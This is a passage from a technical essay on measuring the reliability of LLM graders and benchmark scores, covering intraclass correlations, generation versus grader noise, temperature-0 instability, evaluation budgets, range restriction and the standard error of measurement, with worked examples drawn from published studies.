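Creative tasks can have a lot of generation variance without any grader noise. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle. They worded the prompt ten ways and collected 100 answers to each wording from each model. One of their two measures, fluency, is the number of valid ideas in an answer. Fluency is a fixed metric, so the 33.7% of its variance within model-prompt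 pairs must be generation variance. If those pairs are the targets, the regeneration ICC is about 0.66 even with no grader noise.

Haase and colleagues' other measure, originality, had a within-pair share of only 10.6%. They scored each answer once with an automated system, and their statistical model has no term for re-scoring, so this figure could include some grader noise. Any such noise is probably small, because each answer's score is the mean across its ideas, and answers had about 48 ideas on average.

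### Evidence from scoring the same output again

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) made an early case for testing graders this way in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* They had three small open models pick the best of five answers to each of 55 benchmark questions, and repeated this 100 times, changing only the random seed. In a preliminary test at a temperature of 0.25, agreement among the three graders ranged from 0.17 to 1.00 depending on the seed, so a single run could have supported almost any conclusion about how well they agreed.

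Their main results use McDonald's omega, a reliability coefficient from psychological testing, which ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 at temperatures above zero. These values are hard to compare with an ICC because the formula they print describes the sum of all 100 judgements rather than a single one. The formula also requires numerical data, but the graders chose from the letters A to E, which have no natural order.

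In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three larger open models grade the same outputs three times each and measured each model's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha. On SummaC, where the grader decides whether a summary is consistent with its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions where the grader chose between two models' conversations, the values fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of cases. When rating summaries from 1 to 5, the DeepSeek and Qwen models were fairly consistent on coherence but very inconsistent on fluency.

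*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) comes closest to measuring re-scoring reliability as defined here. It used 29 tasks in ten categories, including writing, coding and ethics, with two fixed responses to each. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored every response 50 times on a 1-to-10 scale at a temperature of 1. The ICC for a single score was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini.

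Yagubyan deliberately chose strong responses, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. A narrow spread of scores lowers an ICC even if the grader is no noisier, so the error in points is more informative here. Repeated scores typically varied by about 0.60 points, which gives the difference between two single scores a typical error of about 0.85. The average gap between the two responses to a task was only 0.19 points for one grader and 0.36 for the other, too small to detect from single scores. Repeated scoring shows only that the remaining differences in score are stable, so the paper goes too far in treating them as genuine differences in quality.

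Other graders have been more consistent. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same solutions to a spacecraft-trajectory problem five times. The ICC was 0.75 for a single score, with a 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.87, and 0.94 for the mean of five. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.977 for Claude Haiku 4.5 over three runs at temperature 0, with 94% of scores identical in all three. Raising the temperature to 0.3 changed little. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) mentions a pilot in which 20 responses got identical scores on two runs, and describes its main task as close to detecting whether particular sentences are present.

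These results come from different graders, tasks and temperatures, so they don't give a typical value for automated graders. Re-scoring reliability can be almost perfect or poor, so researchers have to measure it on the outputs they are studying. An overall figure can also hide differences in noise between tasks. When Yagubyan's graders compared the two responses directly, an average of 3% of verdicts went against the majority on 14 of the 29 tasks, compared with 24% on the other 15. Most of the stable tasks involved knowledge, roleplay or extracting information, and the unstable ones were mainly coding, writing and reasoning.

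### Why temperature 0 does not settle the matter

As the rounding effects on busy servers would suggest, running the grader at temperature 0 does not always produce identical scores. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested four graders on one cloud platform, with the model version fixed and the temperature at 0. Each grader judged the same stored outputs from ten models ten times. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts where the grader compares each output with a fixed reference answer, two runs of the same grader disagreed on 0.13% of verdicts for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, the rate for Sonnet 4.5 was 9.7%.

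The instability was concentrated in a minority of cases. Gemini's verdict never changed on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, but on the rest, two runs disagreed roughly 40% of the time. Ayyagari suggests rounding, hardware differences and how some models route requests internally as possible causes, but did not test them. He also did not disable caching, in which a provider returns a stored answer instead of computing a new one. The true disagreement rates could therefore be higher, and caching could explain some of the difference between graders.

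In Yagubyan's comparisons, setting the temperature to 0 cut the average share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. He attributes the remaining minority verdicts to the provider's servers. But his protocol also shuffles the order of the two responses between trials, so a grader that favours the first response could change its verdict even without a server effect.

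Even when scores repeat exactly, greedy decoding may only be hiding close decisions. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, who found a reliability of 1 at temperature 0 for every grader and benchmark, call this "fixed randomness". Messing (2026) adds in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that greedy decoding can commit a long chain of reasoning to early word choices that do not reflect the range of answers the grader would otherwise give.

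At temperature 0, a slightly different sentence in a regenerated story can still change the grader's reasoning and its score. Because the new score repeats perfectly when the story is re-scored, the nested model counts the change as generation variance. In the wavering-grader example, if temperature 0 turned all the noise into fixed reactions to wording, N would fall from 1.8 to 0 and G would rise from 0.2 to 2.0. Re-scoring reliability would rise from 0.55 to 1.00 while the regeneration ICC stayed at 0.50, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the stories were uneven.

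Averaging several sampled judgements is often better than turning sampling off to hide the noise. When Haldar and Hockenmaier compared their graders with human labels on SummaC, a majority vote over three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than a single run. For two of the three graders, this gain was several times the usual variation between runs. They also conclude that turning sampling off reduces accuracy, but the evidence for this is weaker because the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points were no larger than the variation between runs.

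### CyclicJudge: several outputs and several graders

Few studies vary both the outputs and the grading. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) varied both, using five models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model answered the 80 MT-Bench questions ten times, and all five then graded every answer from 1 to 10, giving 4,000 scores per answering model.

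Their estimators have the same form as those of the nested model, but with five different graders instead of one grader scoring repeatedly. The first four rows below are their variance components, where a scenario is a prompt and the grader component is the spread of the graders' offsets. The last row is an approximate regeneration ICC for a single score from one grader, calculated as scenario / (scenario + generation + residual). The formula omits the grader component because one grader's offset shifts all the scores equally.

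| Component | Qwen | Llama | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 1.530 | 0.882 | 0.634 | 0.408 | 0.393 |
| Generation | 0.266 | 0.238 | 0.076 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Grader | 0.947 | 0.503 | 0.339 | 0.435 | 0.427 |
| Residual | 1.486 | 1.130 | 0.564 | 0.661 | 0.830 |
| Approximate ICC | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

Claude has the lowest ICC, 0.32, even though its estimated generation variance is zero. Its ICC is low because its scenario variance is small compared with the residual. Qwen has the highest generation variance but an ICC of 0.47, so a reader who judged consistency by ICC would wrongly conclude that Claude's outputs vary more than Qwen's.

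Each grader scored each answer only once, and the MT-Bench default that Zhu and colleagues followed sets the grader's temperature to 0, so the residual contains interactions as well as grader noise. For example, one grader may be lenient on coding questions and strict on essays. With a single grader, that leniency would affect the score of every regenerated answer to a coding question, making scores more consistent within prompts and raising the ICC. The values in the last row are therefore probably too low. If the whole residual consisted of such interactions, Claude's ICC would be 1. Applying the one-way formula to each grader's 800 scores separately would give the exact values.

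The same interaction makes the zeros doubtful. A grader's leniency on a coding question affects all ten answers equally, so it doesn't add to the variation between answers, but it does increase the residual. The estimator subtracts the residual from that variation, so the interaction lowers the estimated generation variance. The zeros are negative estimates that Zhu and colleagues set to zero, as is customary. Claude's result is compatible with a generation variance of up to 0.17 (the residual of 0.830 divided by five graders). The zeros are therefore weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that stronger models produce more deterministic outputs, though that conclusion may be right.

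The experiment was repeated with five regenerations on MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations with 50 scenarios and scores from 1 to 5. The same calculation gives approximate ICCs of only 0.07 to 0.14. Scenario variance was tiny, between 0.005 and 0.034, because every scenario tests the same skills with a different simulated patient.

CyclicJudge, the method that gives the paper its name, allocates a fixed number of grader calls by generating a new output for every call and assigning the five graders in rotation. Each grader appears equally often, so the graders' offsets cancel. Having all five graders score each output would cover fewer outputs with the same number of calls, and picking a random grader for each new output would add the offsets to the noise.

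Zhu and colleagues checked how often the top-ranked model on MT-Bench differed from the full panel's choice when they used five calls per scenario. This happened in 51% of resamples when one randomly chosen grader did all the scoring, 33% with random assignment, 27% with all five graders per output and 20% with rotation. At 50 calls, the rate fell to 0.2% with rotation but stayed at about half with a single grader. The comparison is with the panel's own average, so it can't detect errors that all five graders share. Rotation also gives each output only one score, so it works well for ranking models but can't separate generation variance from grader noise.

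### How to spend a budget

The components also show where extra scores will do the most good. If a researcher wants a model's mean score over n prompts, with k outputs per prompt and r scorings per output by one grader, the variance of that mean is:

B/n + G/(nk) + N/(nkr)

More prompts reduce all three terms, more regenerations reduce the last two, and more scorings reduce only the last. Zhu and colleagues add a term for the choice of graders, which adding prompts or outputs does not reduce. The next table gives the standard error of the mean (the square root of the formula) for five ways to allocate 1,200 grader calls in the two invented evaluations.

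| Prompts | Outputs per prompt | Scorings per output | Standard error, uneven outputs | Standard error, wavering grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| 400 | 3 | 1 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| 100 | 12 | 1 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| 100 | 4 | 3 | 0.157 | 0.148 |
| 100 | 1 | 12 | 0.195 | 0.153 |

Adding new prompts is by far the most effective use of an evaluation budget, even when the grader is very noisy. Published results are consistent with this. Messing found that when estimating models' accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan based on estimated variance components. On a safety benchmark with 141 items, using three graders and three wordings of the prompt cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repeats of every call reduced it by only another 5%,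 at 120 times the cost. Ayyagari found that on Arena-Hard the limited set of prompts alone left six of the nine neighbouring pairs in Gemini's ranking statistically inseparable, and adding grader noise did not raise that number.

Repeated scoring becomes worthwhile when new prompts are unavailable and outputs are expensive. For a fixed set of prompts, the most efficient number of scorings per output is

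r = √(N/G × cost of one output / cost of one scoring)

If generating an output costs as much as scoring it once, this gives three scorings per output for the wavering grader and, rounded up, one for the uneven outputs. If generating costs four times as much as scoring, the first number rises to six and the second stays at one. But for someone who has to accept or reject one particular story, the relevant error variance is N/r, which only more scorings of that story can reduce.

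A comparison of two models should use the same prompts for both. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that analysing the difference between the models' scores on each prompt can remove much of the noise from the choice of prompts, since a hard prompt tends to lower both scores. The noise from regenerating answers remains, but more outputs per prompt will reduce it.

Scoring one output per prompt once is the most efficient way to estimate a mean, but it can't estimate G or N. A reliability study therefore needs some repetition at every level, though not equal amounts. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, re-scored only a subset, running each automated metric ten times on 200 sampled instances per task. The resulting uncertainty was small compared with the full range of model scores but similar to the gaps between neighbouring models, so *MÖVE* recommends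 reading the ranking as broad tiers.

A smaller version is enough for many purposes. With 100 prompts and three regenerations of each, the first scoring takes 300 grader calls, and re-scoring one randomly chosen output per prompt takes 100 more. Half the average squared difference between each re-scored output's two scores estimates N. The variance within prompts in the first 300 scores estimates G + N, so subtracting the estimate of N gives an estimate of G. If the errors are roughly normal, the estimate of N has a typical error of about 14%. That means 1.8 ± 0.25 for the wavering grader and 0.2 ± 0.03 for the uneven outputs, so the study would easily tell them apart. It would be less precise about a small generation variance, since the estimate of the wavering grader's G of 0.2 would have a typical error of about 0.3.

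The subset should be a random sample of all the outputs, because noise varies a lot between tasks. The second scoring should use the same settings as the first, with caching turned off. If the temperature is 0, a third scoring with sampling turned on can reveal close decisions.

The mean-square formulas assume that every output is scored the same number of times. When the number varies, a mixed-effects model can estimate all three variances together using every score. Standard statistical software can fit such a model. NIST, the US standards agency, used models of this family on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and recommends explicit statistical modelling for AI evaluation. Messing suggests fitting such a model to a small pilot before using the variance formula to choose the main design. The pilot still needs enough prompts to estimate B, the component that usually matters most for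 the budget.

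## The spread of the targets: why one grader can earn many coefficients

A researcher can change the ICC a great deal by choosing different prompts, even if the grader, the model and the noise stay the same. The between-prompt variance B depends on how much the prompts differ from one another.

### Range restriction

In the worked example with an ICC of 0.70, the four prompts have mean scores of 8, 6, 4 and 6. Suppose the researcher replaces the highest- and lowest-scoring prompts with more ordinary ones. The means become 7, 6, 5 and 6, and the one-point scatter around each mean stays the same.

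| | Original prompts | More similar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 8, 7, 9 | 7, 6, 8 |
| Prompt B | 6, 5, 7 | 6, 5, 7 |
| Prompt C | 5, 4, 3 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Prompt D | 6, 7, 5 | 6, 7, 5 |
| MSB | 8 | 2 |
| MSW | 1 | 1 |
| ICC | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The variance of the means falls from 2.67 to 0.67, so MSB falls from 8 to 2, and the ICC is (2 − 1) / (2 + 2 × 1) = 0.25. Spreading the means out to 9, 6, 3 and 6 instead would raise the ICC to 0.85. By Koo and Li's labels, the reliability would be "poor", "moderate" or "good" depending on the prompts, even though a single score is equally noisy in all three cases.

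Measurement specialists call the drop from 0.70 to 0.25 range restriction. Its size is easy to predict because B/W equals ICC / (1 − ICC). If the standard deviation of the targets' true averages doubles, B becomes four times as large while W stays the same, so an ICC of 0.50 rises to 0.80. Halving the standard deviation would instead lower the ICC from 0.50 to 0.20.

In Yagubyan's re-scoring experiment, 55.3% of the variance across both graders lay between the 29 questions, and Yagubyan concludes that every point of signal in a score comes with almost a point of noise. But the amount of signal depends on the responses he chose, which were all strong. If their true average scores had been spread twice as widely, the same noise would have left 83% of the variance between questions.

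The same exam can have different reliability coefficients depending on how widely its candidates' marks vary. Tighe, McManus and colleagues (2010), in *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality*, simulated 10,000 candidates taking a medical exam with a reliability of 0.9 and a pass mark of 60%. When all the candidates took it twice, their two marks correlated at 0.897. When only the 1,565 who had passed the first time took it twice more, the correlation was 0.704. The exam was the same, but removing the weaker candidates had reduced the standard deviation of the marks from about 10 percentage points to 5.85.

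Tighe and colleagues also report on real specialist exams from 2009. The infectious diseases exam had a reliability of 0.94 and the geriatric medicine exam only 0.48, yet the typical error in a mark was almost the same, at 2.97 and 2.86 percentage points. The reliabilities differed because the six infectious diseases candidates varied far more in ability than the 15 in geriatric medicine. Only the infectious diseases exam met the minimum reliability of 0.8 that the UK regulator favoured at the time. Tighe and colleagues point out that an exam board could also raise its reliability by encouraging very weak candidates to enter. Someone testing a grader could likewise raise its coefficient by adding a few prompts that the model always answers badly.

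### The standard error of measurement

The typical error that barely differed between the two exams is the standard error of measurement, √W. A researcher who knows only the ICC and the standard deviation of the scores can calculate it as

standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − ICC)

The estimated standard deviation of a single score, √(B + W), is 1.83 for the original prompts and 1.15 for the more similar ones. Multiplying each by √(1 − ICC) gives a standard error of 1 in both cases (1.83 × √0.30 and 1.15 × √0.75). In a regeneration study, this error includes real differences between outputs as well as the grader's own error, √N.

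Anyone who acts on an individual score needs to know its error in points. Even with a reliability of 0.9, 458 of the 1,565 simulated candidates who passed the exam failed it the second time, because many of their marks were close to the pass mark. A developer who discards every story below 6 has the same problem with stories that score close to 6. *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015) criticises the common advice that a reliability above 0.80 or 0.90 makes a test precise enough for individuals, and recommends using the standard error of measurement instead.

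The error in points also determines how large a difference between two scores must be before it is unlikely to be noise. *Cross-cultural adaptation and measurement properties of the French version*, a study of a questionnaire for people with artificial limbs, calculates this smallest detectable change as 1.96 × √2 × the standard error of measurement. With an error of 1 point it is about 2.8 points, so two scores on a whole-number scale would have to differ by at least three. For the average change in a group of n people, the threshold is √n times smaller, and by the same formula a uniform change in scores across 100 prompts would be detectable at about 0.28 points.

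The ICC is more useful when the aim is to tell targets apart, for example to find the prompts a model handles worst. An error of 1 point is small if the prompts' averages range from 2 to 9 but large if they all lie between 6 and 7. *How Replicates Can Inform Potential Users of a Measurement Procedure* recommends comparing the error with the variation in the population when users don't yet know the quantity well enough to say how much error is acceptable. Its example is new psychological questionnaires. A 1-to-10 score for originality is much the same, since few people could say how much a one-point difference matters.

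The ICC is the better basis for comparing two graders on the same outputs, because a grader that uses a narrow part of the scale will have a small error in points without being more precise. Halving every score in the worked example would halve the standard error of measurement to 0.5 and leave the ICC at 0.70. When one grader scores two sets of prompts, it is better to compare the standard error of measurement, which doesn't depend on how varied the prompts are. *Psychometrics for physicians* quotes professional testing standards that recommend reporting this error alongside any coefficient for subgroups. In a writing test, that would mean separate figures for poems and stories, which may differ in spread.

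A ceiling on the scale also distorts the standard error of measurement, because it can hide some of the scatter in scores for high-scoring prompts. Tighe and colleagues recommend using the standard error for a randomly chosen candidate, but not for individuals at the extremes.

Authors are sometimes too quick to blame range restriction for a low ICC. In *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) had four models recommend treatment in 40 invented cases of blood-vessel disease. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o then graded every answer from 0 to 12. The study tested agreement between graders and did not regenerate the answers. The ICC within each model was between −0.149 and 0.048. Dinc and Ardic attribute the negative values to a ceiling effect, since both graders gave GPT-4o and Claude at least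 85% of the available points.

That could explain GPT-4o's ICC of −0.123, but not Llama 3.3's, which is the lowest. The graders gave Llama only 56% and 63% of the points, far from the ceiling. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, they differed by 158 points out of 480, or about 4 points per case. Dinc and Ardic suggest that one grader gave credit for good reasoning even when the answer addressed the wrong case, while the other gave almost none. That would be a real disagreement, and adding more varied cases would not remove it.

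### Prompts, models and pairs as targets

When Dinc and Ardic pooled all four models, the ICC rose to 0.153. One reason to expect an increase is that each target was now a pair of a model and a case, rather than a case given to one model, so differences between models also counted as signal. How the targets are defined determines which differences count as signal and which count as error.

Suppose several models answer many prompts, and the variance of a single score has four parts:

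- 0.5 from differences between models
- 1.5 from differences between prompts
- 0.5 from some models being better suited to some prompts
- 1.0 from regeneration and grader noise

The same four numbers give very different coefficients:

| Targets | What changes at each repetition | Signal | Error | ICC | Standard error of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, for one model | Output | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
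| Model-prompt pairs | Output | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Models, one score each | Prompt and output | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.14 | 1.73 |
| Models, mean over 100 prompts | Prompts and outputs | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Models, mean over a fixed 100 prompts | Outputs | 0.505 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

When the targets are one model's prompts, the ICC shows how well a single score can separate the prompts that suit the model from those that don't. When the targets are models, differences between prompts add noise, and a single score is very weak evidence of which model is better. Averaging over 100 prompts removes almost all of that noise. A leaderboard can therefore rank models very reliably even if the grader's individual scores are poor, so a reliable ranking is no evidence that the grader can judge a single story.

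*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) reports a coefficient for models. Its benchmark generates reasoning problems in which new facts, such as an exception to a general rule, can overturn an earlier conclusion. Eight models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.1, answered two types of problem, and the targets were the 16 combinations of model and problem type. For each type, 20 random seeds each produced a new set of 30 conversations, and each score was a model's accuracy over one set. A program worked out the correct answers in advance, so no language model did the grading.

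The ICC was 0.949 (95% interval 0.938 to 0.963), and Sadhu and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect stable properties of the models. The average accuracies, however, ranged from 47% to 93%. The published standard deviations give a typical error of 3.3 percentage points per score, and combining them with the average accuracies reproduces the ICC.

Someone choosing a model is unlikely to be deciding between one with 47% accuracy and one with 93%. On the easier problem type, the six strongest models had accuracies from 86.7% to 93.2%. With only these six as targets, the same published figures give an ICC of about 0.31, even though the typical error is still 3.2 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between two of these models in a single run has a typical error of 4.6 points, which is most of the gap between the best and the worst. The benchmark reliably separates weak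 models from strong ones, but one set of 30 conversations is too small to rank the strong ones.

### Repeated runs on GAIA and FRAMES

Mustahsan and colleagues used questions as the targets and proposed that the ICC should help decide whether to trust an improvement in accuracy. They tested agents (language models that can search the web or use other tools) on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions in three levels of difficulty, and the hardest can take any number of steps. FRAMES has 824 questions that require facts from several documents, and the study used a random sample of 50.

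Most agents attempted each question 64 times. A language-model grader, o4-mini, scored each response 1 if it contained the known correct answer and 0 if it did not. Attempts that ran for more than 120 seconds counted as wrong. The variation within a question therefore includes the effects of timeouts, changes in search results and any inconsistency in the grader. That inconsistency was not measured in the study but was expected to be small.

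The next table shows the results for GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search. The paper reports the between-question variance B and the ICC, which together give a within-question variance of B × (1 − ICC) / ICC.

| Questions | Agent | Accuracy | Between-question variance | Within-question variance (calculated) | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.100 | 0.078 | 0.561 |
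| GAIA Level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.185 | 0.054 | 0.774 |
| GAIA Level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.119 | 0.061 | 0.662 |
| GAIA Level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.187 | 0.064 | 0.745 |
| GAIA Level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.304 |
| GAIA Level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.094 | 0.629 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.174 | 0.063 | 0.735 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.088 | 0.090 | 0.496 |

On GAIA, GPT-5 had higher accuracy and a higher ICC at every level. Mustahsan and colleagues take this to mean that it was more capable and more consistent, and write that accuracy improvements are "only trustworthy if ICC also improves". On FRAMES, GPT-5 was the most accurate of eight agents but had the lowest ICC, while six of the others ranged from 0.62 to 0.71. By the paper's rule, its accuracy gain of almost 14 points over GPT-4o would be suspect.

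GPT-5's ICC on FRAMES is lower than GPT-4o's for two reasons. Its results varied more within questions, with a variance of 0.090 against 0.063. Its between-question variance was also only half as large, because it usually succeeded on most of the questions and they differed less in difficulty for it. The second difference has the larger effect. Starting from GPT-4o's ICC of 0.735, the higher within-question variance alone would lower the ICC to 0.66, while the halved between-question variance alone would lower it to 0.58.

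On GAIA Level 3, the same calculation weakens the paper's favourable conclusion. GPT-5's ICC was twice GPT-4o's, but its within-question variance was also more than twice as large. GPT-4o's results varied little because it nearly always failed.

With scores of 0 and 1, this dependence on accuracy is unavoidable. If an agent passes a question with probability p, the variance of one result on that question is p(1 − p). W is the average of p − p² over the questions, and B is the variance of p, which is the average of p² minus the square of the overall accuracy μ. When the two are added, the p² terms cancel:

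B + W = μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ)

The total variance depends only on overall accuracy. It peaks at 0.25 when accuracy is 50% and approaches zero as accuracy nears 0% or 100%. On GAIA Level 3, accuracies of 6.6% and 44.2% give total variances of 0.06 and 0.25. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* describes a similar complication in medical trials, where the variance between clusters of patients depends on the overall proportion with the outcome.

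The identity also shows why the ICC works well as a tiebreaker between agents with similar accuracy, as Mustahsan and colleagues suggest. If two agents have the same accuracy on the same questions, their total variance is the same, so the one with the higher ICC must be more consistent within questions.

The rule fails when accuracy differs. Suppose an old agent always passes half the questions and always fails the rest, so its accuracy is 50% and its ICC is 1. A new agent also always passes the first half, and it passes each question in the second half 80% of the time. Its accuracy is 90%, its between-question variance is 0.01, and its within-question variance is 0.08, so its ICC is only 0.11. The new agent is no worse on any question, but under the rule nobody should trust the improvement.

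Predictable failure has some value, since a developer who knows which questions an agent fails can send those questions elsewhere. This is part of the paper's case for stable components in larger systems. In this example, though, it is no reason to keep the old agent, because the new one is just as reliable on the questions the old one passes.

The standard error of the difference, not the ICC, shows whether lucky sampling could explain an accuracy gain. With 64 attempts at each of 50 questions, rerunning the FRAMES attempts would typically change the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o by only 0.7 percentage points. So GPT-5 was clearly better on these 50 questions, despite its lower ICC. A new set of questions could change the gap more. The 95% intervals for the two accuracies, 69% to 86% and 52% to 75%, overlap because there are only 50 questions, though comparing the agents question by question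 would give a more precise answer.

The paper itself cautions that a low ICC can mean either that the agent is inconsistent or that the questions vary too little in difficulty. It recommends publishing the within-question variance, which would help readers tell the two explanations apart, but its tables omit this figure.

### An ICC that falls as trials increase

Mustahsan and colleagues also report that the ICC falls as the number of attempts grows and levels off after 8 to 16 attempts on the easier GAIA levels and about 32 on Level 3. They suggest using these numbers to decide how many attempts a study needs. But most of the decline comes from their formula, which uses the uncorrected variance of the question means as B.

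With k attempts per question, the expected result is roughly

(B + W/k) / (B + W/k + W)

For GPT-4o on GAIA Level 3, the published 64-attempt results imply a W of about 0.044 and a corrected B of about 0.018. Putting these values into the formula gives the last row of the table, which the paper does not report.

| Attempts per question | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported ICC | 0.428 | 0.382 | 0.341 | 0.322 | 0.313 | 0.304 |
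| ICC predicted from the formula | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

The prediction is somewhat too high at two attempts and very close from eight onwards. For the other five combinations of agent and level, it matches the reported two-attempt value to within about 0.01. The paper is right that using few attempts overestimates the between-question variance, but subtracting W/k would largely remove this bias at any number of attempts. An ICC from two attempts would still be less precise than one from 64. The levelling off mainly shows when the bias has become too small to notice, so it is a poor guide to how many attempts a study needs.

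### Comparing the coefficient with an error-free grader

If the ICC depends so much on the targets, a researcher needs to know what value a good grader would get on them. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* proposes calculating the same coefficient from gold labels, the scores known to be correct. The result is the ICC an error-free grader would get on the same responses.

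To get such labels, the paper used 210 artificial answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and each answer contained a random selection of them. Some of the missing claims were replaced by a sentence on the same topic with different content, so that length and vocabulary would not reveal the right verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a yes-or-no verdict on each claim and returned usable verdicts for 180 answers. It was wrong on 4.72% of the claims.

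The coefficient was Kuder–Richardson formula 20 (KR-20), which measures internal consistency, or whether an answer that satisfies one checklist item tends to satisfy the others. It is essentially the consistency ICC for the mean of ten columns, where each column is a checklist item. KR-20 was 0.522 for Claude's verdicts and 0.523 for the gold labels. A perfect grader would reproduce the gold labels and also score 0.523, so Claude's 0.522 does not show that it is a mediocre grader.

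The near-identical values are partly a coincidence. When the paper introduced errors into the gold labels at Claude's error rates but independently of one another, KR-20 fell to 0.470 on average. Claude's actual errors tended to occur in the same answers, which made the items look more consistent and raised the coefficient again. With only 13 questions left in the data, the 95% interval for the difference between the two coefficients also runs from −0.073 to 0.074, so a modest effect of grading errors remains possible.

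A simulation separates the two influences more clearly. It drew each answer's expected share of correct claims from a range and varied the width of that range. At a width of 0, every answer had an expected share of 50%, and at 0.8 the expected shares ranged from 10% to 90%. The table gives the average KR-20.

| Width of the range | No errors | 4.72% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
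|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.27 |

With Claude's error rate held fixed, the coefficient ranges from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on which answers are graded. A grader that is wrong 10% of the time on moderately varied answers gets almost the same coefficient (0.45) as one that is wrong twice as often on more varied answers (0.46). The paper objects to a study by Choi and colleagues that treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model cannot judge, because reliability also depends on the answers being graded.

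The same check works for a regeneration ICC if each output has a gold score. Even an error-free grader would have an ICC of B / (B + G), which is below 1 whenever the outputs for a prompt differ in quality. If the gold scores give an ICC of 0.60 and the grader's scores give 0.85, the higher value is a warning that the grader may be missing differences between outputs or reacting to something that all the outputs for a prompt share, such as their subject.

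Gold labels can also be used to measure the grader's error rates directly, and *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* recommends reporting these next to the coefficient. Claude accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so a pass mark applied to its scores would let too many answers through. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer rewriting the checklist could start with those five.

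## What regeneration leaves fixed: the grader, its instructions and its version

Regenerating outputs with new seeds changes the text the grader scores. The grading model, its version, the wording of its rubric and the scale normally stay the same, so any error they produce every time looks like agreement. Generalizability theory, the branch of measurement theory that splits score variance by source, shows which errors an ICC can detect.

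A facet is a set of similar conditions of measurement. In *Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (1992) gives the example of Smith, an investigator planning a writing test. Her prompt facet contains every essay prompt she would accept, and her rater facet contains every rater she would accept. Together, these facets make up her universe of admissible observations. For an automated grader, the facets would include the output, the grading model, the wording of the instructions, the scale and the model version.

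A coefficient can generalize over a facet, such as the grader, only if the study sampled several of its conditions. A regeneration study samples several outputs per prompt but keeps the grader, its instructions and its version fixed. Its ICC estimates how well a score would repeat if the same version of the grader, with the same instructions, scored a new output. It gives no information about another grader that the researcher would have accepted just as readily.

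Holding a facet fixed can change a coefficient a great deal. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) had seven language models and two trained people score two stories and two emails by each of 30 students of Chinese. For emails scored by a single model, the variance was 0.345 between students, 0.433 from some students doing better on one email task than the other, and 0.417 from the models. If the task is fixed, the 0.433 counts as signal, and the coefficient is (0.345 + 0.433)/1.195 = 0.65. If the task could have been a different one, the 0.433 counts as error, and the coefficient falls to 0.345/1.195 = 0.29.

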